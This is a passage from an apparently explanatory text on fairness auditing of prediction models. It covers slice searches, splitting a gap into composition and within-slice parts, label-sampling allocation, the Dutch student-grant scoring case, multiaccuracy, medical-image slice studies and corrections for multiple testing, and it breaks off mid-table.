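Oak Bank's error rates differ between the groups only because a larger share of group A has a short history. A slice search would find the 30% error rate among people with a short history, and if the bank reduced it to 5%, the gap between the groups would disappear. The search can't show that group A is affected most, but a survey showing that 60% of group A and 20% of group B have a short history would be enough to establish this without a label for each applicant, provided that both groups have the same error rate within each slice.

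Elm Bank's gap is entirely within slices. Without labels, the auditor sees an error rate of 15% among people with a short history and 15% among people with a long one, so the search finds no difference. Slicing by any other feature on which the groups do not differ would give the same result. The auditor can only apply the size limit to each slice. Since group A makes up half of each, its error rate could be anything from 0% to 30%.

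A gap within slices can come from a model that uses the protected attribute or from something the lender never recorded, like the illness in the earlier credit-history example. The within-slice part would be zero if the slices accounted for every feature the model uses and group membership didn't help predict repayment once those features were known. An auditor can't check the second condition without attribute labels.

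Even with labels, the split depends on which group's error rates the auditor uses to measure the composition part. Suppose again that 60% of group A and 20% of group B have a short history. This time the error rates for short and long histories are 30% and 20% in group A, and 5% and 15% in group B, so the total gap is 13 points. The difference in credit histories reduces the gap by 4 points if the auditor uses group B's rates, but adds 4 points if the auditor uses group A's. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that this choice can reverse a study's conclusion, so an auditor should report both versions. The split also becomes unreliable when the groups barely overlap. If nobody in group B has a short history, the data contain no group B error rate for short histories to compare with group A's.

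### A test on healthcare data

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured miscalibration, meaning predictions that are too high or too low on average. Their method divides people into "pockets" of similar cases, then measures the average prediction error in each pocket and the difference in that error between groups.

To form pockets of similar people, the researchers train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Two people count as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch. A second set of pockets, based on a simpler linear model, catches errors that follow one strong predictor. The researchers don't use race, sex or the audited model's errors to form either set. They form the pockets on one part of the data and test them on another.

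Modenesi and colleagues applied the method to a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted what patients would cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues had already shown that it understated how ill Black patients were. Modenesi and colleagues converted the score into a prediction of the number of chronic conditions and tested it on 48,784 synthetic records based on the original ones. Each record covered one patient for one year.

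The score was too low by 0.78 conditions in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the records. It was too high in the four healthier groups. These errors cancelled out, so the score looked accurate overall, with an average of 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed.

An auditor could have found all of this without race labels. With the labels, the researchers found that the score understated Black patients' number of conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. Part of this gap arose because 49% of Black patients' records were in the high-blood-pressure pocket, compared with 33% of white patients'. There was also a gap within pockets, which was statistically significant in three of the five. In the high-blood-pressure pocket, it was 0.61 conditions.

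These figures allow a rough estimate of the two parts. The average error was about 1.2 conditions lower in the high-blood-pressure pocket than elsewhere, and the share of records in that pocket was 16 percentage points higher for Black patients. If both groups' other records were spread the same way over the healthier pockets, composition explains about 0.16 × 1.2 = 0.2 of the 0.65-condition gap. Most of the gap would then be within pockets, where a search without labels could not have found it.

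The study also contains a gap like Elm Bank's. The researchers trained a model to predict costs and then converted it in the same way. It overstated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and the gap was significant in all five of the forest's pockets.

In 15 of 17 simulated scenarios where the researchers planted an error for one demographic group, their method located it better than the strongest alternative way of grouping people. The method is weaker on errors on features unrelated to the outcome, which its pockets tend to mix together. When the researchers planted errors of that kind for everyone, a search based on the model's own errors did better. The healthcare findings come from synthetic records, which may differ from those of real patients.

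### When the recorded outcome is biased

Both kinds of audit treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so both can miss a bias in it. The healthcare score's cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients. But Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so an audit against costs alone could not detect that the score understated Black patients' needs.

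Imagine a hospital with 100 ill people in each of two groups. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of them in group A and 60 in group B, and a model predicts those diagnoses perfectly. The model therefore misses 10% of the ill people in group A and 40% in group B. Measured against the records, though, it makes no errors, so an attribute-based audit finds equal error rates, a slice search finds nothing, and the size limit appears to rule out a problem in any group, whatever its size.

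To fix this, the auditor needs a better measure of the outcome, such as a laboratory test given to everyone regardless of diagnosis, rather than more attribute labels. Modenesi and colleagues could count chronic conditions instead of costs. When they trained a model on that count, the Black–white gap fell to 0.13 conditions overall and was not significant in any pocket.

### Adding a few labels to a slice search

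When an auditor can obtain some attribute labels, using many of them in the slice that a search has flagged is a good way to find out who is in that slice, but it often gives a poor estimate of a group's overall error rate.

Suppose a lender has 100,000 customers and knows which decisions about them were wrong. A search flags a slice of 5,000 people for whom the model does badly. The auditor asks 500 people in the slice and 500 outside it whether they have a disability, and everyone answers. In the slice, 40% say yes, compared with 10% outside it, so disabled people are clearly overrepresented in the slice.

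But about 83% of the group's 11,500 members are outside the slice. The slice contains about 2,000 disabled customers (40% of 5,000), and the rest of the file contains about 9,500 (10% of 95,000). The auditor has labelled only 50 of those 9,500.

If the lender was wrong about 60 of the 200 disabled people labelled in the slice and 5 of the 50 labelled outside it, the error rates are 30% and 10%. Pooling the 250 people gives 26%, which is far too high because it counts the slice too heavily. The auditor has to weight each rate by the number of group members it represents:

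(2,000 × 30% + 9,500 × 10%) / 11,500 = 13.5%

The 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, and nearly all of it comes from the 50 people outside the slice. The same 1,000 labels would have given a more precise answer if the auditor had divided them differently:

| Labels in the slice | Labels outside it | Disabled people found | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 7.0 points |
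| 50 (as in a random sample) | 950 | 115 | 6.2 points |
| 140 | 860 | 142 | 5.7 points |

The even split finds the most disabled people but gives the least precise estimate of their error rate. Sampling at random, without using the slice, would have given a more precise estimate.

The last row follows a rule Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, that the number of labels in each part of the population should be proportional to the part's size multiplied by the spread of the quantity being measured. The spread is about three times as large in the slice, where more people belong to the group and the model makes more errors, as in the rest of the file, but the rest of the file is 19 times as large as the slice. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) derives the same rule for evaluating prediction models with a limited number of outcome labels.

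The auditor doesn't know the spreads before collecting labels. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes how to update estimates of them as labels arrive and choose where to sample next. If the auditor also has a model that predicts the attribute, the active sampling method in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) can use that model to decide whom to label.

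The even split's one advantage is that it labels 200 disabled people and 300 others in the slice, so the auditor can compare their error rates there with a margin of about 8 points. The lender needs labels in the slice if it wants to know whether the slice has a gap like Elm Bank's.

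## Whether high-error slices match protected groups

Researchers can test whether a search for high-error slices finds protected groups by running it without attribute labels, then using the labels to see who is in the slices. The findings so far are mixed. Slices overlapped with protected groups when members shared features that the search could detect and that also affected the model's results. In medical images, the slices mostly reflected how the images were taken, and one search missed a racial gap that labels revealed.

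### The Dutch student-grant audit

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a scoring rule to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming a grant for living away from their parents. The rule scored more than 350,000 students based on their type of education, their age, and the distance between their address and their parents'. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe or with at least one parent who was) and announced €61 million in compensation.

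The appendix by Holstege and colleagues gives the formula:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education and runs from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest vocational level. R₂ depends on age and distance, and is highest for young students who live near their parents. R₃ adds up to 30 points for some students over 20, based on their registration records. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. For example, a 19-year-old living 8 km from their parents had an R₂ of 65. With no R₃ adjustment, such a student would score 78 at the lowest vocational level and 52 at university, so DUO would treat only the vocational student as high risk.

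Holstege and colleagues applied HBAC, the clustering method described earlier, to the 2014 data. They left out 34,050 students for whom the rule gave no rating, which left 214,599. The search produced three clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical members | University students living far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living near their parents |
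| Rated high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European migration background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The clusters with a higher share of high-risk ratings also had a higher share of students with a non-European background. The difference in ratings also appeared in the fifth of the data that the researchers had set aside for testing, where the rule rated 49% of cluster 3 and 14% of all other students as high risk. In the 2019 data, the search found two clusters. In one, the rule rated 17% of students as high risk, and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 46% and an estimated 36%.

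The match came from two of the rule's inputs. Vocational students and students living within 10 km of their parents were more likely to have a non-European background, and the rule gave both higher scores. Age mostly had the opposite effect, because the rule gave lower scores to older students, who were more likely to have such a background.

This is weaker evidence for slice searches than it looks, because the search clustered students on education, age and known distance, the same three inputs that the rule used. A large difference in ratings between clusters was therefore almost guaranteed. The inputs have only 160 possible combinations, and students with the same combination got the same score apart from the R₃ adjustment. An auditor with the formula could have listed the high-scoring combinations without clustering.

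The clusters also did not reveal anyone's migration background. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each combination. It rounded counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for fewer than ten people, so the shares are estimates. Without these figures, an auditor would have seen that the rule targeted vocational students living near their parents, but could only have suspected a link to migration background. An earlier audit had already used the same figures to find the disparity, so the researchers knew about it beforehand.

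The audit also measured risk ratings, not errors. Rating a student as high risk is a mistake only if the student really lived away from home, and DUO had established this for only 3,179 students. The comparison therefore tests demographic parity. Holstege and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that European law on indirect discrimination concerns a rule's adverse effect on a group. But the audit cannot show whether DUO wrongly suspected students with a non-European background more often than others.

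Even here, cluster 3 and the group of students with a non-European background overlapped only partly. By the estimates in the table, 59% of cluster 3 had a Dutch or other European background, and about 65% of the students with a non-European background were in the other two clusters. If background made no difference to ratings within each cluster, the rule would have rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk and 18% of the others. That 10-point gap is much smaller than the 47-point gap between clusters 1 and 3, so an auditor who used the clusters as stand-ins for the groups would have greatly overstated the disparity.

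### Predicting a model's mistakes

The method that Kim and colleagues call multiaccuracy auditing does look for errors. The auditor trains a second, simple model to predict where the first one is wrong. If f is the probability that the first model gives to an outcome and y is the true outcome (0 or 1), the residual error is f − y. A model passes if, for every rule c that the auditor's simple model could learn,

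|E[c × (f − y)]| ≤ α

where α is a small limit that the auditor chooses. If c marks the members of a group, the left side is the measure of average bias used earlier for proxy groups. The auditor doesn't need to name the group, because the simple model searches for whichever rule best predicts the residual.

The same search can improve the predictions:

1. The auditor fits a simple model, h, to the residuals, using only the features of each case.
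2. If the average of h × (f − y) is above α, the auditor has found a pattern in the errors.
3. The auditor multiplies each prediction by e^(−ηh) and rescales it, where η sets the size of the step. This lowers predictions where h indicates that they are too high and raises them where they are too low.
4. The auditor repeats the process until no pattern above α remains.

The auditor also searches separately among cases where the original model predicted 1 and those where it predicted 0. This helps protect groups for whom the model was already accurate.

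Kim and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted faces into male and female, using the parliamentary portraits from the Gender Shades audit. They used 855 portraits to find and correct errors and 415 to test the result. The method stopped after five rounds. For comparison, they also retrained the last two layers of the original network on the same 855 portraits. The table gives the share of faces misclassified, which they could break down only because the portraits had skin and sex labels:

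| | Original | After multiaccuracy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Women | 21.6% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Darker skin | 18.8% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Multiaccuracy reduced the number of mistakes among the 88 darker-skinned women from 35 to 11. In the first round of its search, the highest-scoring portraits were all of women, both Black and white. By the second round, the search appeared to have narrowed to darker-skinned women.

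But the auditor did have one of the two protected attributes for every portrait, because the outcome label in this task was the person's sex. Only skin type was hidden. Buolamwini and Gebru had also chosen the portraits to balance sex and skin type, and darker-skinned women made up 21% of them. Retraining the model on those portraits, also without skin-type labels, worked better than the audit. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the choice of faces, although retraining requires access to the inside of the model, which an outside auditor may not have.

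Each group's share of the portraits also matters in theory. Kim and colleagues prove that a group's error rate is at most 2(α + τ)/γ, where γ is the group's share of the data and τ measures how far the best available rule is from separating the group's members by their true outcomes. If α + τ is 0.02, the limit is 19% for a group that makes up 21% of the data and 91% for a group that makes up 4.4%, as darker-skinned women did in one of the older face collections.

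Kim and colleagues also tested models that predicted something other than a protected attribute. One used census data, with race and sex removed, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Its error rate was 24.9% for white men and 4.8% for Black women, and the method reduced these to 18.3% and 4.5%. The errors were concentrated among white men, a group few people would expect a fairness audit to protect. If few Black women in the data earned more than $50,000, their low overall error rate could hide a high error rate among those who did.

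In a third test, the researchers invented a disease whose link to people's real health data differed by age and sex, then hid both attributes. The original model was wrong about 36.8% of older women, the worst-served group. The method reduced this to 26.5%, but older women remained the worst-served group.

### Slices that follow the image instead of the patient

Chest X-rays are a harder test, because race and sex are not what the model is supposed to predict. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 X-rays. They ran a simplified version of Domino, the slice search described earlier, and compared its 15 slices with 17 recorded groups, such as women, Black patients and patients X-rayed from the side.

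The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the slices and from 80% to 94% across the recorded groups. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the search reveals larger gaps than the usual comparison of groups. But the range depends heavily on one slice:

| | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 87% | 47% | 6% |
| White patients | 87% | 43% | 6% |
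| Black patients | 83% | 60% | 11% |
| Slice A5: patients the model flagged | 61% | 98% | 98% |
| Slice A10: flagged patients, some with pacemakers | 76% | 77% | 24% |
| Slice A9: women with tubes or other devices, often flagged | 77% | 59% | 17% |
| Slice A0: men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 5% |

In slice A5, the model predicted an enlarged heart for 98% of the patients, whether or not they had one. About 61% of the patients had one, so the model was right about 61% of the time. The search used the model's predictions to form the slices, and A5 consisted mostly of patients the model had flagged. Accuracy across the other slices ranges from 76% to 92%, only slightly wider than the range across the recorded groups.

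Other slices are more informative. The model missed 90% of the enlarged hearts in slice A0, but its accuracy there was above average because few of the men in it had an enlarged heart. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have overlooked this slice.

The slices were most strongly linked to how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side, and to the model's own scores. Sex had a mild influence on five of the 15 slices. Only slice A10 was significantly linked to race or ethnicity, and that link was to Pacific Islanders. The search therefore didn't pick out Black patients, although the model clearly violated equalised odds when assessed with the recorded labels. Its true positive rate was 17 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients, and its false positive rate was nearly twice as high.

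The team's earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern. When the researchers added artificial hospital tags to X-rays so that a model would rely on them, the search recovered the resulting gap without using tag labels. In unaltered X-rays, the slices did not correspond well to sex, age or ethnicity. In photographs of skin lesions, they corresponded to the lesion's colour and size but not to the patient's sex.

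These searches group images that a neural network represents as similar. A side-view X-ray looks very different from a front view, but a Black patient's X-ray may look much like a white patient's. The searches can therefore find a demographic gap only if the groups' images differ in a way that the network represents.

### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

A slice that doesn't match a protected group can still explain why a model performs worse for that group. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models performed differently for male and female patients, even when trained on equal numbers of each. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a slice search to look for the cause in a model that detects collapsed lungs.

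The best and worst slices differed in how many patients had a chest drain, and the model was more confident that a lung had collapsed when a drain was visible. Among patients without a collapsed lung in one of the two data sets, 23.0% of males and 14.7% of females had a drain, so reliance on drains would affect the sexes differently.

Olesen and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's performance on men and women before and after equalising the share of each with drains. The difference was significant before (p < 0.001) but not after (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, though some of it may have remained. The researchers note that men and women in the slices may also have differed in their other illnesses.

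They then looked at a model for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and noticed wires from heart monitors in the images. Among patients without the condition, wires were visible in 95% of a sample from the worst slice and 10% of a sample from the best. Among patients with it, wires were visible in 50% of the sample from the worst slice and 99% of the sample from the best. The model seems to use the wires to predict atelectasis. The researchers suggest this could explain the gap between the sexes for this condition too, but they did not repeat the balancing test.

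Under the earlier split of a gap, the drains are a composition effect, like the short credit histories at Oak Bank. Fixing the model's reliance on drains should therefore help, even if training doesn't use patients' sex.

### When context and demographics combine

Sometimes neither a demographic group nor a photographic condition shows the full problem alone. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited models that classify faces as male or female by crossing demographic attributes such as race and age with context, such as lighting, image quality and glasses. These are the accuracies of one widely used type of network, ResNet-50, on three collections of faces:

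| Collection | Overall | Worst single context | Worst combination of demographics and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (bright light) | 65.9% |
| FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low image quality) | 71.7% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blur) | 91.4% |

On UTKFace, bright light lowered accuracy by about 6 points, while accuracy for the worst combination was 26 points below overall accuracy. Aslam and colleagues conclude that auditing only demographic groups can hide serious failures. This is plausible, but their tables don't give the worst accuracy for demographic groups without context, so readers can't tell how much such an audit would have missed. The 65.9% figure would also fit a group as small as 44 faces, which would give it a margin of error of about 14 points.

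In the CelebA row, the worst combination was more accurate than blurry photographs as a whole. That would be impossible if the combinations included every blurry photograph, so the audit must have left some out, perhaps because it ignored combinations with too few faces. An auditor should therefore report single contexts as well as combinations.

CIFA is an attribute-based audit, since it needs labels for both demographics and context. For two of the collections, the researchers had a computer estimate lighting from brightness and image quality from sharpness. An auditor who already has demographic labels can add context labels like these with little extra work.

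### How closely slices match other recorded groups

Results on text give a rough idea of how well slices match groups under favourable conditions. Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, clustered texts by their meaning and the model's predictions, then compared the clusters with recorded groups that the search had not used. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

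Agreement between clusters and groups was 0.64 for tweets grouped by disaster, 0.62 for reviews grouped by company, 0.56 for texts grouped by subject area, and only 0.27 for security documents grouped by source. The clusters were useful even when they matched the groups poorly, since training on extra examples chosen using them also improved results for the worst-served source.

None of these groups is defined by a protected attribute. Tweets about the same disaster use similar words, which makes them easy to cluster, while people of different races may write very similar reviews. The fifth collection, of hate speech, came closest because it has labels for the communities each post targeted. Rao and colleagues left it out of this comparison because a post can target several communities.

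### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can also train a model to fail on a known slice and see whether a search finds it. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, did this by deliberately mislabelling some of the training images. They first used artificial pictures of simple shapes, so they knew every fault in each model. They then repeated the test on photographs, with faults such as failing to recognise zebras as animals. The table gives the share of planted faults that each method found:

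| Method | Artificial pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot, which compresses the model's representation of each image to two dimensions before clustering. For artificial images, they counted a fault as found if the slices in which at least 80% of images were affected together contained at least 80% of all affected images. For photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%, and the best method still missed more than half of the faults.

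Two of their findings are bad news for fairness audits. The methods found fewer faults when a model had several, partly because they merged different faults into one slice. Most methods also did worse on narrowly defined faults, such as elephants with people, than on broad ones, such as zebras. Intersectional subgroups are narrower than groups defined by one attribute, so they are probably harder to find too. The planted faults were also severe. In the artificial pictures, the models were wrong about nearly every affected image, whereas a real model that fails one group more often is usually still right about most members of that group.

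Later methods do better on standard tests. *DEXTER* (2025) generates words that describe what a classifier responds to, then gathers the images that match them. It was tested on a hair-colour classifier trained on celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. *DEXTER* outperformed earlier methods at identifying the slice of blond men, which is partly defined by a protected attribute. The conditions were favourable, because sex is usually visible in a photograph and the training data linked it to hair colour. *CB-SLICE* also beat its competitors on known slices, by up to about 65 percentage points over one older method, and revealed some faults that nobody had planted. Its advantage probably comes from building slices only from errors, but it works only on models that make predictions through named concepts.

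### What people make of a slice

A slice of images is of little use until someone can say what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could do this. They showed 15 computer science students 12 sets of 20 photographs each and asked them to describe the kind of image on which an object-recognition model was failing. Some sets were slices from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors.

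The researchers then found new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on other photographs of the same object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, even though PlaneSpot had found more planted faults in the other study.

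Students were no more likely to describe a slice correctly when it looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the slices from the two methods. This is because the searches tend to select errors. If a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people, a search could return only the other 10%, and anyone looking at that slice would wrongly conclude that the model fails on zebras with people.

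The students also often disagreed. Three of them saw each slice, and for slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time and three different descriptions 30% of the time. Those slices contained photographs of objects such as trains and broccoli, and faces could be harder to agree on. Three people might describe the same slice as women, as people with dark skin or as badly lit photographs. To find out who was right, an auditor would need a new sample of faces labelled for sex, skin tone and lighting, including faces that the model classified correctly.

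## Small groups and false findings

A fairness audit can report a gap that is due to chance or miss a real one. Both risks grow as the groups get smaller and more numerous. A search for high-error slices is more prone to false alarms because it examines so many slices. An attribute-based audit usually makes fewer comparisons, but it often misses real gaps in small groups because the auditor can't choose how many people belong to them.

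### How chance produces bad slices

If a model is equally accurate for everyone and an auditor tests 1,000 slices at the 5% significance level, about 50 slices will appear to differ from the rest of the data by chance. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) makes the same calculation for 100 tests and gets about five false findings. An auditor who compares only women with men and Black people with white people runs two tests, and has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the chance is 64%.

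The observed error rate of the worst group in a long list is especially misleading. If a model has a true error rate of 10% for each of 100 groups of 25 people, there is a 61% chance that at least one group will have seven or more errors, an observed error rate of at least 28%. About seven groups will have no errors. If each group had 2,500 people, the worst would typically have an observed error rate of about 11.5%.

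Counting the same people repeatedly also creates false findings, as it would have in the British police test. Herlihy and colleagues analysed 4,282 recordings, made by only 105 people, that were used to test five commercial speech-recognition systems. When they treated the recordings as independent, race and gender appeared to interact (p < 0.001). The evidence of an interaction disappeared when they first averaged each speaker's results, but the separate differences by race and by gender remained.

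### How small is too small

Some groups are so small that even the most extreme result cannot be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum sizes for demographic parity in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a lender refuses 90% of all applicants, a group in which everyone is refused needs at least 35 members before the auditor can call the difference significant. This is because 35 people who each have a 90% chance of refusal will all be refused about 2.5% of the time, which is the cutoff on each side of a two-sided 5% test.

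Smaller groups can be enough when the lender refuses fewer applicants overall. In a group of ten, the auditor needs six refusals if the lender refuses 30% of all applicants, eight if it refuses 40%, and nine if it refuses 50%.

Ferrara and colleagues show that fixed thresholds, which ignore group size, can flag chance differences as disparities and miss real disparities. For example, if a lender approves half of all applicants without regard to group, a group of ten still has a 38% chance of four or fewer approvals, which fails the 80% rule of thumb for approval ratios. In a group of 10,000, an approval rate of 42% passes, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

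Under their alternative, the auditor uses an ordinary significance test if the group and the people outside it each have at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals. Otherwise, the auditor treats all possible rates as equally likely, updates that assumption with the observed counts, and draws many plausible values for the gap. The auditor then reports a violation only if zero falls outside the middle 95% of those values.

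### Testing on new data

The simplest protection against false findings from a search is to search one part of the data and test the results on the rest, as Holstege and colleagues did for their clusters. An ordinary significance test is valid only if the auditor chose the hypothesis before seeing the data. The auditor must therefore define each slice and choose the test before looking at the held-out data, and then test only once. The auditor also must not use the held-out data to choose the search's settings, such as the minimum cluster size. In simulations with real differences between clusters, splitting the data made those differences slightly harder to detect.

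A statistically significant finding is not necessarily important. In the held-out data from the Dutch student-grant audit, the scoring rule rated 18.9% of the middle cluster as high risk, compared with 20.8% of everyone else. With 42,920 students in that data, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about twice in a million tries. But the gap is only about two percentage points, while the worst cluster differed from everyone else by 35.

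### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction, which Holstege and colleagues also used, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and an overall level of 5%, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.00005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

The table shows roughly how many people a slice must contain for an auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting an error rate of 20%, when the rate in the rest of a large data set is 10%:

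| Slices tested | p-value needed | People needed in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 140 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 240 |

Testing 1,000 slices instead of one requires less than three times as many people in each slice. A slice of several hundred people can be large enough, but most intersectional subgroups in a small file are too small to test this way.

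Splitting the data reduces the correction, because the auditor corrects only for the slices that reach the final test. If a search picks five slices out of 1,000, the auditor divides the significance threshold by five and needs about 125 people from the slice in the held-out data. If the held-out data is half the file, the slice needs about 250 people in all, roughly as many as it would need if the auditor corrected for all 1,000 tests without splitting. Splitting is better when nobody can say how many slices the search considered, as with clustering.

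The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. Instead of trying to prevent every false alarm, it limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value ≤ (rank / number of tests) × chosen rate

then reports that slice and every slice ranked above it. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03 and five values above 0.2, and the chosen rate is 5%. The cutoffs for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the auditor reports four slices. Bonferroni would require each p-value to be below 0.005 and would report only one.

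The guarantee depends on how the tests are related, and it applies to the whole list. An auditor who reports 40 slices should expect up to two to be false, without knowing which. That is a reasonable risk for developers deciding what to investigate, but a regulator making an accusation about one group needs more. (Chung and colleagues used alpha-investing for a similar purpose in Slice Finder.)

### Borrowing strength from related groups

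Corrections reduce false alarms but do not make small groups easier to measure. Herlihy and colleagues divided a sample of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes into 32 subgroups by race, age and gender. The sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were 80 or older. Only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Eight subgroups had fewer than ten people, and nearly half had fewer than 25. Auditors often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which removes the people an intersectional audit is meant to examine.

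Their alternative, structured regression, estimates all the subgroups together:

1. The auditor calculates the ordinary rate Z_a for each subgroup a, such as its error rate.
2. The auditor describes each subgroup by its race, its age band and its gender, and adds a separate marker for the exact combination. Other averages can go in too, such as how often members visited hospital in the past year.
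3. A regression predicts each subgroup's rate from this description. It chooses the coefficients θ to minimise

Σ (predicted rate − Z_a)² / σ²_a + λ × Σ |θ|

where σ²_a is the variance of Z_a. Dividing by it gives small, noisy subgroups less influence.

4. The auditor chooses λ, the penalty on large coefficients, by checking which value best predicts data left out of the fit.

The regression returns the ordinary rates if λ is zero and the same rate for every subgroup if λ is very large. For values in between, the estimate for elderly Hispanic women draws on other Hispanic patients, other women and other elderly people, and departs from that pattern only as far as the data justify.

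The researchers tested the method on repeated samples from about 74,000 admissions, for which they could calculate the true rates. It was substantially more accurate than the ordinary method, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. A rival method had narrower intervals, but they missed the true rate too often.

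Two older and simpler methods did nearly as well. One of them, empirical Bayes, moves each subgroup's rate towards the average, and moves it further for smaller subgroups. This improves overall accuracy but can hide a high error rate in a small subgroup. Suppose the average error rate is 10%, true rates typically differ from it by five percentage points, and a model is wrong about three of the six people in a subgroup. The method estimates that subgroup's error rate at about 16% instead of 50%. For a subgroup of 600 with 300 errors, the estimate is about 48%.

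For most small subgroups the lower figure will be closer to the truth. But if the model really is wrong about half of all elderly Hispanic women, this method will hide most of the problem. An auditor should therefore publish the raw counts alongside the estimates, and try to find more members of any small subgroup with a high raw rate.

### Decoys in audits of language models

An auditor can also measure what differences chance alone produces in the data being searched. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) does this with a procedure called JANUS. The auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and calculates how much the model's error rate differs between questions with and without each property. JANUS then shuffles the yes and no labels among the questions to create decoys, which have no real connection to the errors.

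The auditor chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is no more than 10%:

estimated false share = (properties / decoys) × decoys above threshold / properties above threshold

Suppose an audit tests ten properties and 200 decoys, and six properties and eight decoys exceed a threshold. We would expect 10/200 × 8 = 0.4 of the ten properties to exceed it by chance. That is about 7% of the six that did, so the threshold is acceptable. The six properties then have to show a gap of at least ten points in the same direction on held-out questions.

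Repantis and colleagues first tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, on 160 questions about codes hidden in linked tables. The model answered 102 correctly. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them related to questions that required a long chain of lookups. The error rate was 65% on those questions and 7.5% on the rest.

JANUS confirmed nothing on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. SliceLine, an ordinary slice search, returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on the first and 85% to 93% on the second. An auditor could easily have taken these for real weaknesses. In a separate analysis of the second benchmark, one property had a gap of 36 points in the discovery data (p = 0.008) but only five points in the held-out data.

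The decoys themselves had no advantage over standard methods. Benjamini–Hochberg, with the same held-out check and 10% limit, confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS and also found nothing on the benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that every finding was false, Benjamini–Hochberg reported at least one in about 1.5% of trials, while JANUS did so in 2.6% to 8.5%. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the 8.5% rate to about 4%.

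Both methods can audit people's results, although the properties in this study described tasks. The study's most relevant finding for fairness is that the audits could miss real gaps. In simulations with the same sample sizes as the audits, JANUS confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be 36 or 37 points in two of the set-ups, and 46 or 47 in the third, for JANUS to have about an 80% chance of confirming it.

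### How many subgroup gaps survive

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts how many gaps remain after both a size-adaptive test and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It tests equal opportunity, so it compares only true positive rates. These are averages over ten random splits of each data set, for models trained without any fairness correction:

| Data set | People in the test data | Subgroups tested | Significant gaps |
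|---|---|---|---|
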